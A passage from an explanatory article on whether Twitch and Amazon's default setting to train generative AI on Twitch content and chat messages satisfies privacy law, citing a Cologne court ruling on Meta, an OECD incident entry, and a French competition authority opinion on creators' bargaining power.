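Twitch and Amazon might satisfy the law without changing the switch if they acted on objections that chatters sent to Twitch's support team. They would still have to tell people clearly about their right to object, and a general privacy page that doesn't mention AI training does this poorly.

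Viewers' messages don't by themselves make the training unlawful. The Cologne court let Meta go ahead even though public posts often contain information about other people. But Meta may have difficulty identifying someone who is only mentioned in a post, whereas Twitch displays a chatter's username beside every message.

### Regulators and Twitch

No data protection authority seems to have announced any action over Twitch's setting by early December 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the setting in its database of AI incidents under the title *Amazon Trains Generative AI on Twitch Content by Default, Prompting Privacy Backlash* (2026), but the OECD cannot enforce privacy law. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the database as its official view.

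France's competition authority looked at Twitch and other video platforms before the setting existed. In a February 2026 opinion, it found that 80% of video creators had weak or very weak bargaining power against the platforms they depend on, PPC Land reported.
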